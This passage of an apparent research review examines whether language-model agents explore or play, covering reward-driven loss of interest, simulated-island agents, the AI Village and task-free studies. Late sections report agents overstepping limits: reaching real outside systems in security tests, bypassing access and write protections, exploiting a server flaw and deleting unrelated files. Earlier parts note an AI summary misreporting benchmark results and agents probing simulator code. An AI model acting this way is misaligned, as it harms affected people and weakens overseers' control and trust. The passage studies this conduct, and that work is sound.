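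The disagreement partly depends on what it means for a base model to be unable to do something. A solution with a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt would be missing from 256 attempts about 97 per cent of the time, but should turn up about 100 times in a million training attempts. Training can also build a solution in stages. If a problem requires two unusual steps that each have a 1 per cent chance, the model takes both about once in 10,000 attempts. Once the model has learned the first step from easier problems, the chance is close to 1 in 100.

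Training can therefore narrow the range of solutions a model produces for familiar problems and still increase the range of new problems it can solve. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the training methods of the time, and suggest that larger training runs and repeated interaction with an environment might do better.

Variety can also decline in work that has no single right answer. In *我们距离RSI还有多远*, a Chinese report on a podcast discussion, 张 writes that OpenAI co-founder John Schulman observed that models trained with reinforcement learning keep reusing the same story themes and character names. Schulman also pointed out that many open models write like Anthropic's Claude because they learn from its outputs, so some of the similarity between models has a cause other than reinforcement learning.

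### Bonuses and limits that preserve variety

Developers can add a curiosity reward to offset the cost of exploring. In the one-logit model the update becomes:

change in θ = learning rate × p(1 − p) × (Δ + bonus)

If exploring lowers reward by 0.1 and the bonus is 0.08, exploring still declines, but at a fifth of the speed. If the bonus is 0.12, exploring increases until the agent does it almost every time. A fixed bonus therefore tends to make the agent explore either almost always or almost never. It also doesn't cancel the factor p(1 − p), so exploring still takes a long time to recover once it has nearly disappeared.

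An entropy bonus can instead keep a mixture. It rewards the agent for keeping both options likely, with a weight τ (tau):

change in θ = learning rate × p(1 − p) × (Δ − τθ)

The two terms in the last bracket cancel when θ = Δ/τ. If exploring lowers reward by 0.1 and τ is 0.05, this happens at a logit of −2, where the agent explores in about 12 per cent of attempts. If p drops below that level, the bonus pushes it back up. But the bonus would also preserve any other habit that lowers reward by the same amount, even a pointless one. If developers remove the bonus and continue training, exploring declines again.

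Cui and colleagues take another approach and restrict the few updates that reduce entropy most. Their method Clip-Cov leaves some of the tokens responsible out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises the model for changing their probabilities too far. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for open-source training software, gives the average scores on seven sets of mathematics problems. It also includes Clip-Higher, which lets updates raise a token's probability further than usual:

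| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

When entropy levelled off under standard training, it was more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. The larger model gained more than the smaller one.

Too much entropy can also harm training. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) warns of entropy explosion, in which a model's choices become so random that the training signal no longer separates good ones from bad. In that paper's experiments, Clip-Higher prevented entropy collapse, but performance still stalled later. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, KL-Cov gave the larger model its best average score, while Clip-Cov's run on that model broke down. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent within 400 steps as the model's answers grew to the length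 limit. Each method was run only once, so the breakdown may have been bad luck.

### When payment reduces interest in people

Psychologists have found that people, too, can lose interest in an activity after being rewarded for it. Edward Deci (1971), in *Effects of Externally Mediated Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*, had 24 students solve block puzzles in three sessions. In the second session, half the students earned a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In the middle of each session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, and the students could do as they liked. From the first session to the third, the time the paid students spent on the puzzle during this break fell by about 50 seconds, while the other students' time rose by about 28 seconds. With so few students, the difference was only marginally significant.

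Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973), in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*, tested 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing. One group drew after being promised a certificate, another received the same certificate as a surprise, and a third received nothing. One to two weeks later, the children who had expected the certificate spent 8.6 per cent of their free time drawing, compared with 18.1 per cent after a surprise certificate and 16.7 per cent after none. The certificate alone didn't reduce interest. The researchers proposed that children who draw to get a reward come to see the reward as their reason for drawing.

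Later reviews disagreed about how general the effect is. Cameron and Pierce (1994) combined about 100 experiments and found no overall loss of interest, except a small one when people expected a tangible reward just for doing the activity. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) objected to how that review grouped the experiments, partly because it included activities people already found dull. Their own analysis of 128 experiments found that expected tangible rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on interesting activities, while praise tended to increase it. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) accepted that some rewards reduce interest in enjoyable activities, but found that rewards increase interest in dull ones. Both sides agree that the effect can occur, and differ mainly on how often it matters outside the laboratory.

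Suppose an agent explores in 20 per cent of its attempts, and policy-gradient training with a reward for exploring raises this to 60 per cent. When the reward stops, the rate should stay at about 60 per cent if exploring doesn't lower the task reward, and decline gradually if it does. Nothing in the update makes the rate drop below 20 per cent just because exploring used to be rewarded. Deci's paid students, by contrast, ended up less interested than they had been at the start. In the drawing experiment, the loss of interest also depended on expecting the reward, whereas a policy-gradient update can work without the policy representing its training reward.

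A language model might still copy the human pattern, because it has learned from text in which people behave this way. Researchers could test this by using a prompt to offer the model payment for an activity, then withdrawing the offer and seeing what it chooses to do next. A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so any drop in the activity would come from how the model responds to the conversation.

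## What do language-model agents do when they have no task?

An agent with a drive to explore should keep exploring when it has nothing else to do. Researchers have given language-model agents tools, memory and time but no task. Some agents built towers and invented games for 30 hours, while others reread the same files until their time ran out.

### Thirteen agents on an island

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed of these studies, *Is this machine playing?*, at MIT. They gave each coding agent, which normally writes software, a body on a simulated island. The island has raised platforms, two high points called the Peak and the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. An agent receives a text list of every object's position, size and colour, without images, and types commands to move, jump, stop, pick up, place or throw.

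Thirteen agents started from identical conditions and ran for 30 hours each. All of them used the language model Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Every hour followed the same steps:

1. Software started a new session with the message "Begin" and showed the agent its notes from earlier hours.
2. Whenever the agent stopped, the software replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."
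3. Five minutes before the end of the hour, the software told the agent to update its notes.
4. The software then cleared the conversation and put every object back in its starting place, but kept the agent's files.

The model's parameters never changed, so an agent could learn from one hour to the next only through its files. The two main files were a log of events and a document of techniques and beliefs.

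The instructions specified no goal or activity, but one file described the agent as naturally curious and easily bored, with a love of exploring and learning.

In early runs, some agents read the simulator's source code. Others worked out from nearby folders that they were part of an experiment and began writing notes about what the researchers were testing. Cloos and colleagues therefore cut the agents off from everything except the island and their own files.

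### Towers, bowling and an experiment

The researchers used Opus 4.7, the same model that ran the agents, to read the transcripts, divide each hour into spans of at least five minutes, and label each span from a fixed list of 25 activities. The activities fell into five groups: building, climbing, laying patterns on the ground, sports and experiments. Other labels covered resting and tidying files.

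Eight of the 13 agents reached the top of the Spire, which is too high for a simple jump, by stacking cubes against it or using the rock as a step. Their first ascents ranged from the second hour to the thirtieth. Four agents built towers at least ten cubes high. One agent set up cubes as pins and bowled the rock at them, and also laid the ring on a platform as a basketball hoop.

Some of the experiments were careful. Agent 1 threw a block straight up during a jump, and the block reached a height of 32, about six units more than the agent had predicted. It guessed that the block inherited some of the agent's upward speed. To check, it threw the same block again, this time while falling. If only the height of release mattered, this throw should still have gone higher than one from the ground. It reached 16, compared with 20 for a standing throw, so the agent's own downward speed must have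 held the block back. The simulator's code confirms this:

block's velocity = throw velocity + 6 upward + 0.35 × agent's velocity

Six of the 13 agents discovered this effect, which the researchers had not known about. An AI coding assistant had added the last term when it wrote the simulator.

Other conclusions were wrong. One agent decided that the ring flew farther than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, although the simulation has no air.

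### How the researchers looked for play

Cloos and colleagues took four signatures of play from earlier theories, including Burghardt's criteria, and found examples of each:

| Signature | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent makes its own rules | Agent 1 surrounded a monument with eight cubes and tried to circle it by jumping from cube to cube without touching the ground. |
| It repeats activities with variation | Agent 1 began by throwing and catching a block. In later hours it walked away and back before the catch, then juggled several objects. |
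| It makes believe | Agent 10 laid out twelve blocks as a clock face and, at 16:00, stood at four o'clock as the hour hand. |
| It holds its goals lightly and acts for the sake of the activity | Agent 1 took a last walk through blocks scattered by its rock throws, knowing that the next reset would remove them. |

The researchers also use a juggling record as an example of the last signature. Agent 10 seemed to have juggled two blocks for 50 cycles, but noticed that this had taken only 2.4 seconds, while a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall. It had been grabbing the blocks again before they left its reach. It cancelled the record and then managed ten genuine cycles in 30.7 seconds. The example is ambiguous, because a coding assistant should also check and correct a suspicious result when working on an assigned task.

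To compare models, Cloos and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 as a judge. It read three runs at a time, one each from Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7, with the model names removed. It picked episodes from the first ten hours and scored each from 0 to 100 on every signature, using examples of human play as a guide. For self-made rules, throwing a ball at a target without any rule scores 0, requiring the ball to bounce exactly three times before it hits the target scores 50, and following a system of such rules scores 100. The judge left out episodes that scored below 50 on every signature.

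Opus 4.7 totalled about five times as much as Haiku on each signature. Because each total is the sum of an agent's episode scores, a gap of that size could come from playing more often, even if each game was no more playful. For example, an agent with 20 episodes scoring 60 each would total 1,200, and one with four such episodes would total 240. Like the rats with numbed backs, Haiku may also have started games that it couldn't carry out. The scores would miss those attempts because they counted only actions with a visible result on the island.

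The four signatures leave out Burghardt's requirement that the animal be relaxed, which has no clear equivalent in a language model. The automatic messages also make it hard to tell how voluntary the activity was.

### What lasted for 30 hours

Cloos and colleagues plotted how many different activity labels the agents had accumulated as the hours passed. This curve is a poor measure of fading interest because a running total can't fall, even if an agent stops doing anything, and this one can't rise above 25, the number of labels on the list. It also misses variety among activities that share a label.

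Agent 12's behavior shows how much detail the labels can miss. In each of 25 consecutive sessions, it laid out a figure on the ground, such as a heart, an anchor, a butterfly, an hourglass or a sailboat. At the start of a session, it checked its list of earlier figures and chose a shape that wasn't on it. After the first few, most of these figures would add nothing to the running total.

This variety depended on the agent's list. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), an agent that set its own tasks sometimes forgot to record that it had finished one, and then set itself the same task in the next run. Encouraging it to save each task, its actions and the outcome produced the most varied tasks. An agent may therefore repeat itself because its records are poor, even if it tends to choose new tasks when it knows which ones are new.

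Exploration and play may also change differently over time. In its first 14 hours, agent 9 climbed the Spire, discovered that throwing the rock hard creates new cubes, tried bowling and basketball, and measured throws from mid-air. From hour 15 to hour 30, it mostly arranged the same cubes, rock and ring in a different pattern each hour, moving from stars and polygons to constellations. Its activity still varied, but it was probably learning much less about the island. Children with a new toy also tend to explore it first and play with it afterwards.

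Discoveries became rarer but did not stop. Five of the six agents that worked out how a jump affects a throw did so by hour 13, but the sixth confirmed it only in hour 23.

Some agents spent part of their time doing nothing. After finishing a monument shaped like a spiral galaxy, agent 9 wrote that it was resting at the edge, and answered several automatic messages with a single full stop. The agents were reset every hour because, without resets, they became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops. Clearing the conversation helped without changing the model's parameters. The long conversation had therefore suppressed the activity without removing the tendency behind it, much as hunger and fear suppress play in rats. However, each reset also brought a new "Begin" message and a tidy island, and either may have helped to restart the agent.

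A false note had a more lasting effect. Agent 12 recorded as "verified" that a jump lifted it only about 0.02 metres, and later wrote that climbing was "a dead end" and not worth trying. Other agents regularly climbed platforms by jumping and moving at the same time. Agent 12 never got onto one, either in its 30 hours or in later tests. Every new session began with the note, which gave the agent a reason not to try again.

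Agent 9 had made a similar mistake and recorded that the rock could not be placed. It later tried again from a greater height and succeeded, which gave it a way up the Spire. Written beliefs can therefore stop an agent from exploring one part of its world while it remains active elsewhere. Rerunning agent 12 without its note would show whether the note alone was stopping it.

### Without the persona, and with other models

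Cloos and colleagues ran five more Opus 4.7 agents without the file describing a curious character. These agents also had a much shorter system prompt, which told them little more than where their files were and how to reach the island. The researchers saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

The agents therefore didn't need to be told they were curious, but they still had some encouragement. They received the message not to stop. They also kept the note template, which encourages experiments because agents are meant to mark beliefs as verified or hypothetical and write down what would confirm or refute a hypothesis. The comparison also concerns the range of activities, and a persona could change how much time agents spend on each one without changing that range. The catalogue of play episodes doesn't include these five runs.

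Changing the model made a larger difference, even when the agents kept the full persona. Five agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five using Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 took up far fewer activities than the Claude agents. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded laying a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or working on their files.

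A judge that analysed each 30-hour run separately found these numbers of play episodes:

| Model | Agents | Episodes | Average per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 495 | 38 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 112 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 75 | 15 |

Each model ran inside its own company's coding assistant, with that assistant's standard instructions and tools, so the gap may come partly from the software. Running all three models in the same assistant would separate the effect of the model from that of the software.

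### What the agents learned

After the 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues gave each of the 13 Opus agents one hour to work on each of four goals. They compared them with 13 new agents that had the same model but empty notes:

| Goal | Agents with 30 hours on the island | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
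| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

The twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, so an agent can build more only by throwing the rock to make extra cubes. Nearly all the experienced agents had learned this.

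To test whether these skills depended on the notes, the researchers deleted one piece of knowledge at a time and ran each edited agent five times per goal. Without its notes on making cubes, agent 2 built two towers on average instead of six, and its other scores did not change. Without its notes on throwing during a jump, agent 1 took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire.

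Experience could also make agents perform worse. Two experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, lower than any new agent's. Agent 7 had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers deleted this false belief, its towers became significantly taller. Even a correct note could lower performance. Agent 1 put more objects on the Spire after losing its throwing technique, probably because it went back to the slower but more reliable method of carrying them up and placing them.

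These tests show that the agents learned from their time on the island, but not that they learned because they played. The new agents they were compared with had spent no time there, so 30 hours of systematic surveying might have produced the same gains or larger ones. A fair comparison would use agents that had spent 30 hours practising assigned exercises. Play-like activity could still have an advantage on goals that nobody foresaw, as with the throwing effect that the designers had missed.

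### Free time without an island

Other task-free agents have had much less to explore. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents only a place to store notes and a way to message a human operator. The prompt told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. After every cycle of work, the agent's closing note to itself became the start of the next cycle. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run, and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

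| Model | Carried out projects | Experimented on itself | Philosophised about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 agent spent its run inventing a search method based on ants, in which a repellent scent marks bad routes. It wrote a program to test the method but couldn't run it, so it looked for errors by reasoning through each step. A Gemini agent predicted its first action in the next cycle, got it wrong, and switched to predicting the general type of action. An Opus agent began with the puzzle of whether a ship stays the same when every plank is replaced, and applied it to its own identity.

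The consistency within models is less striking given the low temperature and small number of runs. Szeider set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to between 0 and 0.2 for every model, so the three runs of each model were likely to resemble each other. The prompt described the agent as designed for "continuous exploration", and the operator's replies sometimes changed the agent's direction. Agents also had little to investigate besides themselves, their notes and the operator. When a later Opus model was placed on an island, it built, climbed and threw things.

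Ou (2026), in *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, describes an informal experiment in which coding agents on an empty computer had to decide for themselves what to do over 42 rounds. Each time Ou restarted the experiment, Claude built Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow and die, and OpenAI's Codex built a to-do list. Both agents kept adding to the same project until the code became unmanageable. They stayed active without a task but did little searching for new projects.

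The strongest contrast with the island comes from *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), which placed ten models, most of them small or fairly old, among the files of imaginary public services, such as a city budget or hospital staffing plans. In 1,800 runs, the prompt was "Do what you want.", "You have no assigned task." or an invitation to explore and decide what to do. In 80.3 per cent of these runs, the agent wrote nothing before its 50 turns or its time ran out. In 18.7 per cent, it produced a document or a task of its own. In an almost empty workspace, agents did so in 16.0 per cent of runs, so having material to work on made no clear difference.

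These agents did look around, opening the service's records in 96.9 per cent of the open-ended runs. But across the whole study, including runs with an assigned task, they reread files in more than a quarter of all turns. Rereading a file that never changes is hardly exploration, unless the agent has forgotten its contents. Some agents seem to have been waiting for orders, since in about a third of the open-ended runs the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, which it had no way to request.

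Output varied more between models than between prompts. Without a task, Gemma-3-12B never produced anything, Claude Sonnet 4 produced something in 32 per cent of runs, and Apertus-8B did in 90 per cent, though most of what Apertus-8B wrote was filler. The island agents were much more active, but they also had a newer model, a world that responded to their actions, far more time and regular encouragement, any of which could explain the difference.

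### A drive, an imitation or a response to the prompt?

Prompts explain much of why the island agents were active. Cloos and colleagues report that the model often ended its turn and waited until the automatic message set it going again. A well-fed kitten needs no such prompt to keep going. But the prompts named no activity, so they don't explain what the agents chose to do. They also don't explain why GPT-5.5 agents with the same persona and messages did so much less.

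Human writing explains much of the content. Basketball, constellations and a heart-shaped memorial come from human culture, and language models have learned from many stories and game guides about people exploring strange places. Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation for what the agents did without a task. Ou treats the recurring projects as a default left over from training.

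Cloos and colleagues reply that memorised examples can't be the whole explanation, because the island was new and the agents learned things there that helped them later. This rules out copying a particular text, but the agents could still have been imitating the general behaviour of a curious explorer, since doing that in an unfamiliar place will also lead to real discoveries.

Imitation alone doesn't easily explain why models differ, since they probably learned from much of the same public text. Later training may explain some of the differences, because task reward could strengthen a coding agent's general habit of looking around before it starts work. That habit would fit the first hours on the island, when an agent measures jumps and tests what it can lift, but it fits agent 12's twenty-fifth ground figure less well.

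Exploration can be both imitation and a trained drive. If a model has learned from human text to investigate whatever is new, and does so across many settings even when this doesn't help its task, then it has a drive to explore, in the sense used here, that came from imitation. Testing versions of one model saved before and after each stage of training could show which stage produced the behaviour. None of these studies did that or looked inside the models for a mechanism.

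### Nothing to lose

The island agents and Szeider's agents had no task to neglect, so they gave up nothing by exploring. A strong drive to explore could therefore look the same as a weak preference for doing something over nothing. The researchers also did not compare short budgets with long ones, so the studies can't show whether exploration would shrink under pressure, as play does in hungry animals.

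One transcript from the island's goal tests comes closer. A new agent whose goal was to build five-block towers finished two, noted that twelve cubes allowed no more, and decided to look at things it hadn't tried. It fetched the rock, later noticed an extra cube nearby, and threw the rock hard to see whether more would appear. It then went back to building and finished at least five towers. The agent explored when it believed its task was complete, and the exploration happened to improve its score. Cloos and colleagues chose this transcript to illustrate a discovery, and did not measure how often agents explored before they finished.

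Kozachek and Srivastava compared agents with and without a task. When the prompt asked for a short text file summarising the files in the directory, 86 per cent of runs produced something, but only half opened the service's records, compared with 97 per cent when there was no task. In these models, agents with a task therefore explored less, even where exploring would have helped.

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks with internet access, long-term memory and no assigned tasks. Each agent had a limited budget, and every call to a language model used up part of it. The agents wrote essays, made websites and composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and one sold a book of its essays for $5.

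At first the agents mostly reacted to messages. In late April the researchers stopped telling the agents in the prompt that they had no independent goals, and instead described them as artificial life living in the real world. Self-started activity then rose steeply. The researchers made other changes around the same time and acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the new description from the agents' own tendencies. Still, the timing suggests that a prompt can strongly affect self-started activity in some systems, even though removing the persona made little visible difference on the island.

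No agent earned enough to support itself, so from 9 May the researchers provided an allowance of $15 a day. The total number of messages fell, while the self-started share stayed high. This may mean that the agents' drive persisted through scarcity, but it could also result from how the researchers counted. They classed a message as self-started if nobody had posted in the previous 15 minutes. When all the agents post less, the gaps between messages grow, so a larger share of them can count as self-started even if the agents' motives haven't changed.

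## Do language-model agents neglect assigned work to follow their own interests?

Dropping an assigned task to look into something else would be better evidence that an agent has a motive of its own than anything it does in free time. The AI Village is a good place to look for this because people set the agents' goal in most weeks and let the same agents choose what to do in others.

### How the Village works

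AI Digest, an initiative that tracks what AI can do, has run the Village since April 2025. Each agent is a commercial language model with its own computer, internet access, a Google account and a place in a shared group chat. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the agent receives a prompt with its situation, its notes and recent events, and picks one action, such as a click or a message. Software carries out the action, takes a screenshot and prompts the agent for its next action. After 40 actions, the software prompts the agent to write down what it wants to remember, and the agent then starts afresh with only its notes. These notes carry over from one goal to the next.

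The organisers usually announce a new goal on Monday and put a reminder of it in each agent's system prompt. They send perhaps one to four steering messages during the week. When agents drift from the goal, the organisers sometimes step in and sometimes wait to see how far the agents will go.

### The free weeks

Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the summaries that AI Digest publishes for every goal, and they contain errors. According to one, Claude Opus 4 quickly completed more than 50 benchmark tests, but the organisers found that it had completed only a fraction of them.

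AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* describes a week in August 2025 when Claude Opus 4 played the number puzzle 2048 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote eight newsletter articles about AI. Several agents spent much of the week documenting supposed faults in their computers. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) describes a free week in October when Claude Sonnet 4.5 made six pieces of computer-generated art, o3 worked on a program to fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day, and GPT-5 archived AI research papers.

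The December projects in AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) included letters to people about AI consciousness and a dashboard of Village activity. In February 2026, the agents focused on the Village itself. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) describes a timeline of 487 past events, a handbook that grew from 7 to more than 45 sections, and 52 essays by Claude Sonnet 4.6, mostly about how agents work together.

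Even in these weeks the agents had instructions, and an agent that started a new project was following them. The October instructions ruled out documents, spreadsheets and bug reports because the agents had been producing so many. The December instructions were to do something entirely new, with clearing inboxes as a suggested side task, which GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 took up. In February, the organisers urged agents to keep acting and not to "sleep, wait, or monitor".

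Many agents also needed prompting to work. In the October week, an organiser had to remind them to stop waiting around. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, the outside observer Kozobarich reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 once stopped work 80 minutes early after a series of technical failures, and that the Village eventually added an automatic nudge for idle agents. The agents on the simulated island needed similar prompting.

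### The same activities in assigned weeks

Three consecutive weeks in 2025 allow a rough comparison between assigned and free time. The descriptions come from the machine-written summaries:

| Week beginning | Goal | Activity unrelated to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Complete as many games as possible | o3 spent the week scrolling through its browser history in search of a spreadsheet |
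| 25 August | Free choice | o3 searched its browser history for a missing spreadsheet, and several agents wrote bug reports |
| 1 September | Hold debates in two teams | Agents stopped debating to document bugs, despite repeated reminders |

The agents' searching and bug reports look much the same whether or not they had a goal, so something other than the goal was causing this behavior, at least in those weeks.

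*What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the AI Village team's review of 16 goals and 19 models, describes GPT-5 and o3 as notorious for neglecting assigned goals to work on spreadsheets "for weeks on end", though the team did not count the hours. The team also found that the later GPT-5.2 did not share o3's habit of abandoning goals, and that agents generally stayed on task longer by the end of the year.

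The organisers warn against generalising from these results. Each model had only one continuing copy with one set of notes, so nobody can tell whether a fresh copy of o3 would also have become absorbed in spreadsheets.

### Curiosity, confusion or habit?

People read curiosity into such behaviour before the Village existed. In October 2024, while Anthropic was recording a coding demonstration of Claude 3.5 Sonnet operating a computer, the model left the task and began looking at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Futurism joked that a human employee who did this would be bored with the job. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* lists the episode among "amusing errors", along with one in which Claude accidentally stopped a screen recording, and gives no cause. The model completed 14.9 per cent of the tasks on a standard test of computer use, compared with 70 to 75 per cent for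 people. A model that unreliable is at least as likely to have clicked the wrong thing or lost track of the task as to have been curious about the park.

Curiosity is also a poor explanation for the Village's spreadsheets. A drive to explore should lead an agent towards unfamiliar things, but o3 kept returning to the same kind of document and searching the same browser history. The agents explored little even when exploring was useful. When the organisers repeated the games goal without a group chat, so that agents couldn't copy one another, each agent stayed with the first game it found.

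Confusion explains more of the neglected work than the agents' own interests do. According to the Village's administrators, the spreadsheet that o3 searched for during its free week never existed. Most of the bugs that agents reported were their own mistakes, such as clicking in the wrong place, and they could not reproduce 48 per cent of those they reported during the debate week. In December 2025, an organiser explained this to two Gemini agents that were building a catalogue of "friction" in their computers. They then dropped the catalogue, which suggests they had been trying to solve a problem they believed was real.

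But corrections don't always work. After the administrators replied that the spreadsheet had never existed, o3 made a "reconstructed" version and asked the other agents to help fill it in. Kozobarich describes agents who spent a day searching for an imaginary document and then treated the correction as an attempt to deceive them. False beliefs can survive in an agent's notes, so continuing after a correction doesn't show that the agent was interested in the activity for its own sake.

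Habit from training is harder to test. Many office tasks involve making spreadsheets, keeping logs and writing reports, so these may be what Soubki and colleagues call hitchhikers, actions an agent produces whatever its goal. Kozobarich's account of the Global Data Mosaic fits this. Agents brainstorming a scavenger hunt for humans added sensor data, civic surveys and an analytics dashboard within five minutes. Each addition made some sense given the one before, but together they obscured the original idea.

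*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) provides more direct evidence that agents can act out of habit. The researchers took 400 moments from recorded runs in three simulated environments and replaced the task description with "xxxx". They kept the history and the current observation, and let the model ask a question if it chose to. Models often kept acting anyway, although they could no longer know what the task was. An agent that sees a half-finished spreadsheet might keep working on it in the same way.

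GPT-5.2 did better than o3 in much the same setting, which also suggests that the models' training matters. Training on office-style tasks is a plausible explanation, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the training was responsible. Even ruling out an accident of o3's history would require testing a fresh copy of o3 with an empty set of notes.

### Pursuing the task too hard

Some of the most serious unintended actions by AI agents in 2026 came from pursuing the assigned task too hard. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security exercises. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic found that the models "never deviated" from trying to solve their exercises and found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned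 task. It attributes the incidents to reckless pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning about whether the environment was real.

Reports from October describe other unintended actions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories: getting around a limit on access to data, getting around a limit on the tool Claude used to fetch web pages, using a software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitting a sensitive form when Claude should not have. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data. The model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

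An agent that searches unfamiliar systems for a way past an obstacle is engaged in instrumental exploration, because it has to get past the obstacle to finish its task. An agent with a drive to explore might instead leave a blocked task for something more interesting, or keep investigating after it had the answer. Researchers could test for this drive in an isolated simulation by giving the agent the answer partway through. If the agent stops searching at once, it was searching to finish the task.

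Several research groups now measure this kind of overreach, which they call overeagerness. *SNARE* (2026) defines it as completing the stated task and also taking unauthorised actions. The agent still completes its task under that definition, so a high score is not a sign of neglect.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, continued 100 real coding sessions, with a second model playing the user for up to three more exchanges. They did this for three coding models in three situations, for a total of 900 audits. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most concerning, the average scores were 1.53 for Kimi K3, 1.50 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.38 for GPT-5.6 Terra. About seven in ten audits scored 1.

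One of the situations comes close to testing for unrequested activity. The user asked only questions, such as why some code was slow, and Kimi K3 treated them as instructions to make changes about twice as often as the next-highest model. But an agent that speeds up the slow code is guessing at what the user wants, not following an interest unrelated to the work.

How often agents go beyond their assigned work depends heavily on how the request is worded. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave agents harmless tasks and counted actions outside the scope, such as deleting unrelated files. Claude Code overstepped in 0.0 per cent of scenarios when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do, and in 17.1 per cent of the same scenarios when the prompt did not. If the agent had wanted to do these things for their own sake, a statement of what was allowed would probably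 not have stopped it completely. A better explanation is that it misjudged the limits of the job, though Qu and colleagues suspect that agents also learn to match the wording of such statements without working out the limits for themselves.

Explicit limits don't always work either. In another of Lim and Neo's situations, the agent had to edit a write-protected file. When the project's instructions prohibited bypassing the protection, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so entirely, but Kimi K3 still did it sometimes.

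### Preferences between tasks

Models have consistent preferences about what to work on. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models by offering two tasks at a time and having the model begin the one it picked. In one experiment, both options were the same task, but one had twice as many items. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Among tasks with the same output length, models generally chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, so they were not just saving effort. *Social Priors* (2026) calls this aversion to tedium the largest known preference in this area of research.

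The gap between tedious and creative tasks was wider in more capable models. The correlation between this gap and a general capability score was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that did not reason first, though the weaker correlation could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models to write about anything they liked, then wrote questions that would prompt similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to every kind of question people had actually asked, including requests for explanations and for help fixing a fault. The leisure questions mostly called for reflection on abstract topics, so the models showed a preference for a certain kind of writing, which need not involve finding anything out.

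A model's preferences among tasks can affect what it does. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a pattern of internal activity in Gemma-3-27B that tracked how much the model favoured a task, and changing the pattern had a large effect on which task the model completed. The pattern scored harmful tasks below harmless ones when the model played its usual assistant character, but above them when it played an evil one. The preferences may therefore belong to the character the model is playing.

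None of these experiments shows neglect, because the models were free to choose. A person who would rather write metaphors than sort words may still sort words well when asked. Wang and colleagues mention that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to improve models' performance by using their preferences as an incentive, with no reliable effect. The aversion to tedium would matter for assigned work if agents did a tedious task worse, or left it unfinished, when something they preferred was available.

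### What real crowding out would look like

Curiosity crowds out a task only if it takes time from work that the agent understood and could have done. As an invented example, suppose an agent has 100 actions to complete a data-entry task that takes about 60. Its computer also holds a folder of unfamiliar material, and the instructions state plainly that nothing in the folder is relevant. Researchers run the task many times under four conditions:

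| Condition | Average actions spent on the folder | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| No folder | 0 | 95% |
| Unfamiliar folder | 50 | 40% |
| Folder whose contents are already in the agent's notes | 5 | 94% |
| Unfamiliar folder, with 200 actions allowed | 50 | 95% |

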